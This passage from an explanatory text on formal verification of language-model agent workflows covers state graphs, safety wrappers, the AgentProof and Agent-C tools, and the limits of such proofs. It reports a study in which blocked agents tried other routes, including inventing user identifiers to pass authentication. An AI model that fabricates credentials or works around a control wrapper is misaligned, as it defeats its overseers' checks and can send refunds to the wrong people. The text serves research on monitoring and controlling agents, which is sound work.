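An engineer can design the agent to satisfy the assumption by giving the model a fresh prompt at every step that contains only the modelled state and a small memory with a fixed format. Twenty yes-or-no entries in that memory multiply the number of possible states by about a million, though the agent may reach only a few of them. This design works well for a robot in a corridor but badly for an agent that repairs software, because that agent has to base its decisions on the contents of the files it has read, and nobody can list all the files it might encounter.

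### Proving the workflow safe for every choice

Many agents run inside a workflow, a conventional program that determines which tools the language model may use at each point. An engineer can try to prove that the workflow is safe whatever the model chooses. The graph then includes a transition for each of the model's options, just as it does for a person's decision to block the robot.

Suppose a language model controls the toy robot through a wrapper that blocks it from driving right from the shelf or lifting a box on battery level 1. The table compares this setup with free choice and with the fixed policy.

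| Arrangement | States | Transitions | Never hits the wall | Can always get back to the dock | Keeps returning if nobody blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no wrapper | 9 | 24 | no | no | no |
| Free choice inside the wrapper | 6 | 16 | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed policy | 6 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

Two simple rules are enough to prove safety and recoverability without querying the model. They can't ensure that the robot does its job, because the model might keep sending it back and forth between position 1 and the shelf and never send it home.

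The safety proof holds for a model of any size, with any transcript, even if an attacker writes the prompt. It also remains valid when the supplier updates the model. But the engineer has to rebuild a graph made from queries after any change to the weights, the prompt or the program that reads the replies.

A workflow proof involves no neural network, so a GPU could search the graph at full speed, but the workflows researchers have checked so far are too small to need one. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four common agent frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a test on 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule that required human approval. The sample is too small to show how common such faults are.

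AgentVerify, another system in their survey, treats the language model's choices as unconstrained within a finite-state machine. It checks separate rules for memory, tool use, skills and human approval, so an engineer can change one set of rules without repeating the other proofs. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias, a category they use for early work with weaknesses such as thin evaluations.

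Workflow proofs need a complete graph before the agent starts, but most deployed agents plan as they go. Some verifiers wait until the agent has written a plan and then translate it into a state graph. According to Dantas and colleagues, the systems tested so far handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies in their survey applied model checking to long software tasks, which can take hundreds of actions. Some of these systems use a language model for the translation, and if it mistranslates the plan, the proof may not apply to the real one.

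State-by-state checking remains largely untested on groups of agents. Checking several agents that run at the same time is PSPACE-complete in the size of their descriptions, and no study in the survey measured how the computing resources needed grow with the number of agents. The two studies of multi-agent systems combined everything into a single automaton.

### What the wrapper can't see

What a workflow proof guarantees in practice depends on whether the facts in the graph are true. Suppose a workflow marks a customer as authenticated once the agent has supplied an account number. The checker can prove that no refund happens before authentication. If the agent can make up a valid-looking number, the proof is still correct, but the refund may go to the wrong person.

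In one study that Dantas and colleagues review in their survey, a wrapper blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the wrapper blocked one approach, the agents tried others, including inventing user identifiers. None of the seven verification and enforcement systems that the survey compares fully addresses false credentials. A wrapper could check each identifier against a database, so that the proof would depend on a more reliable fact.

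The wrapper's response to a forbidden action also affects how useful the agent is. The Agent-C system steers the model towards a permitted tool call instead of just refusing. On retail and airline tasks, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100% of cases with Agent-C, up from 83.7% without it, and its task performance score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. These tasks differ from those in the study of blocked agents, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from offering an alternative.

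Graphs built from queries also depend on a wrapper around the policy. If a network picks an action that isn't available, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. For language models, the program that reads the replies can also fall back on a default action. The proof covers the policy together with these rules. If the real robot instead stops when it receives an invalid command, its closed loop differs from the verified one, so the engineer has to put that rule into the model before building the graph.
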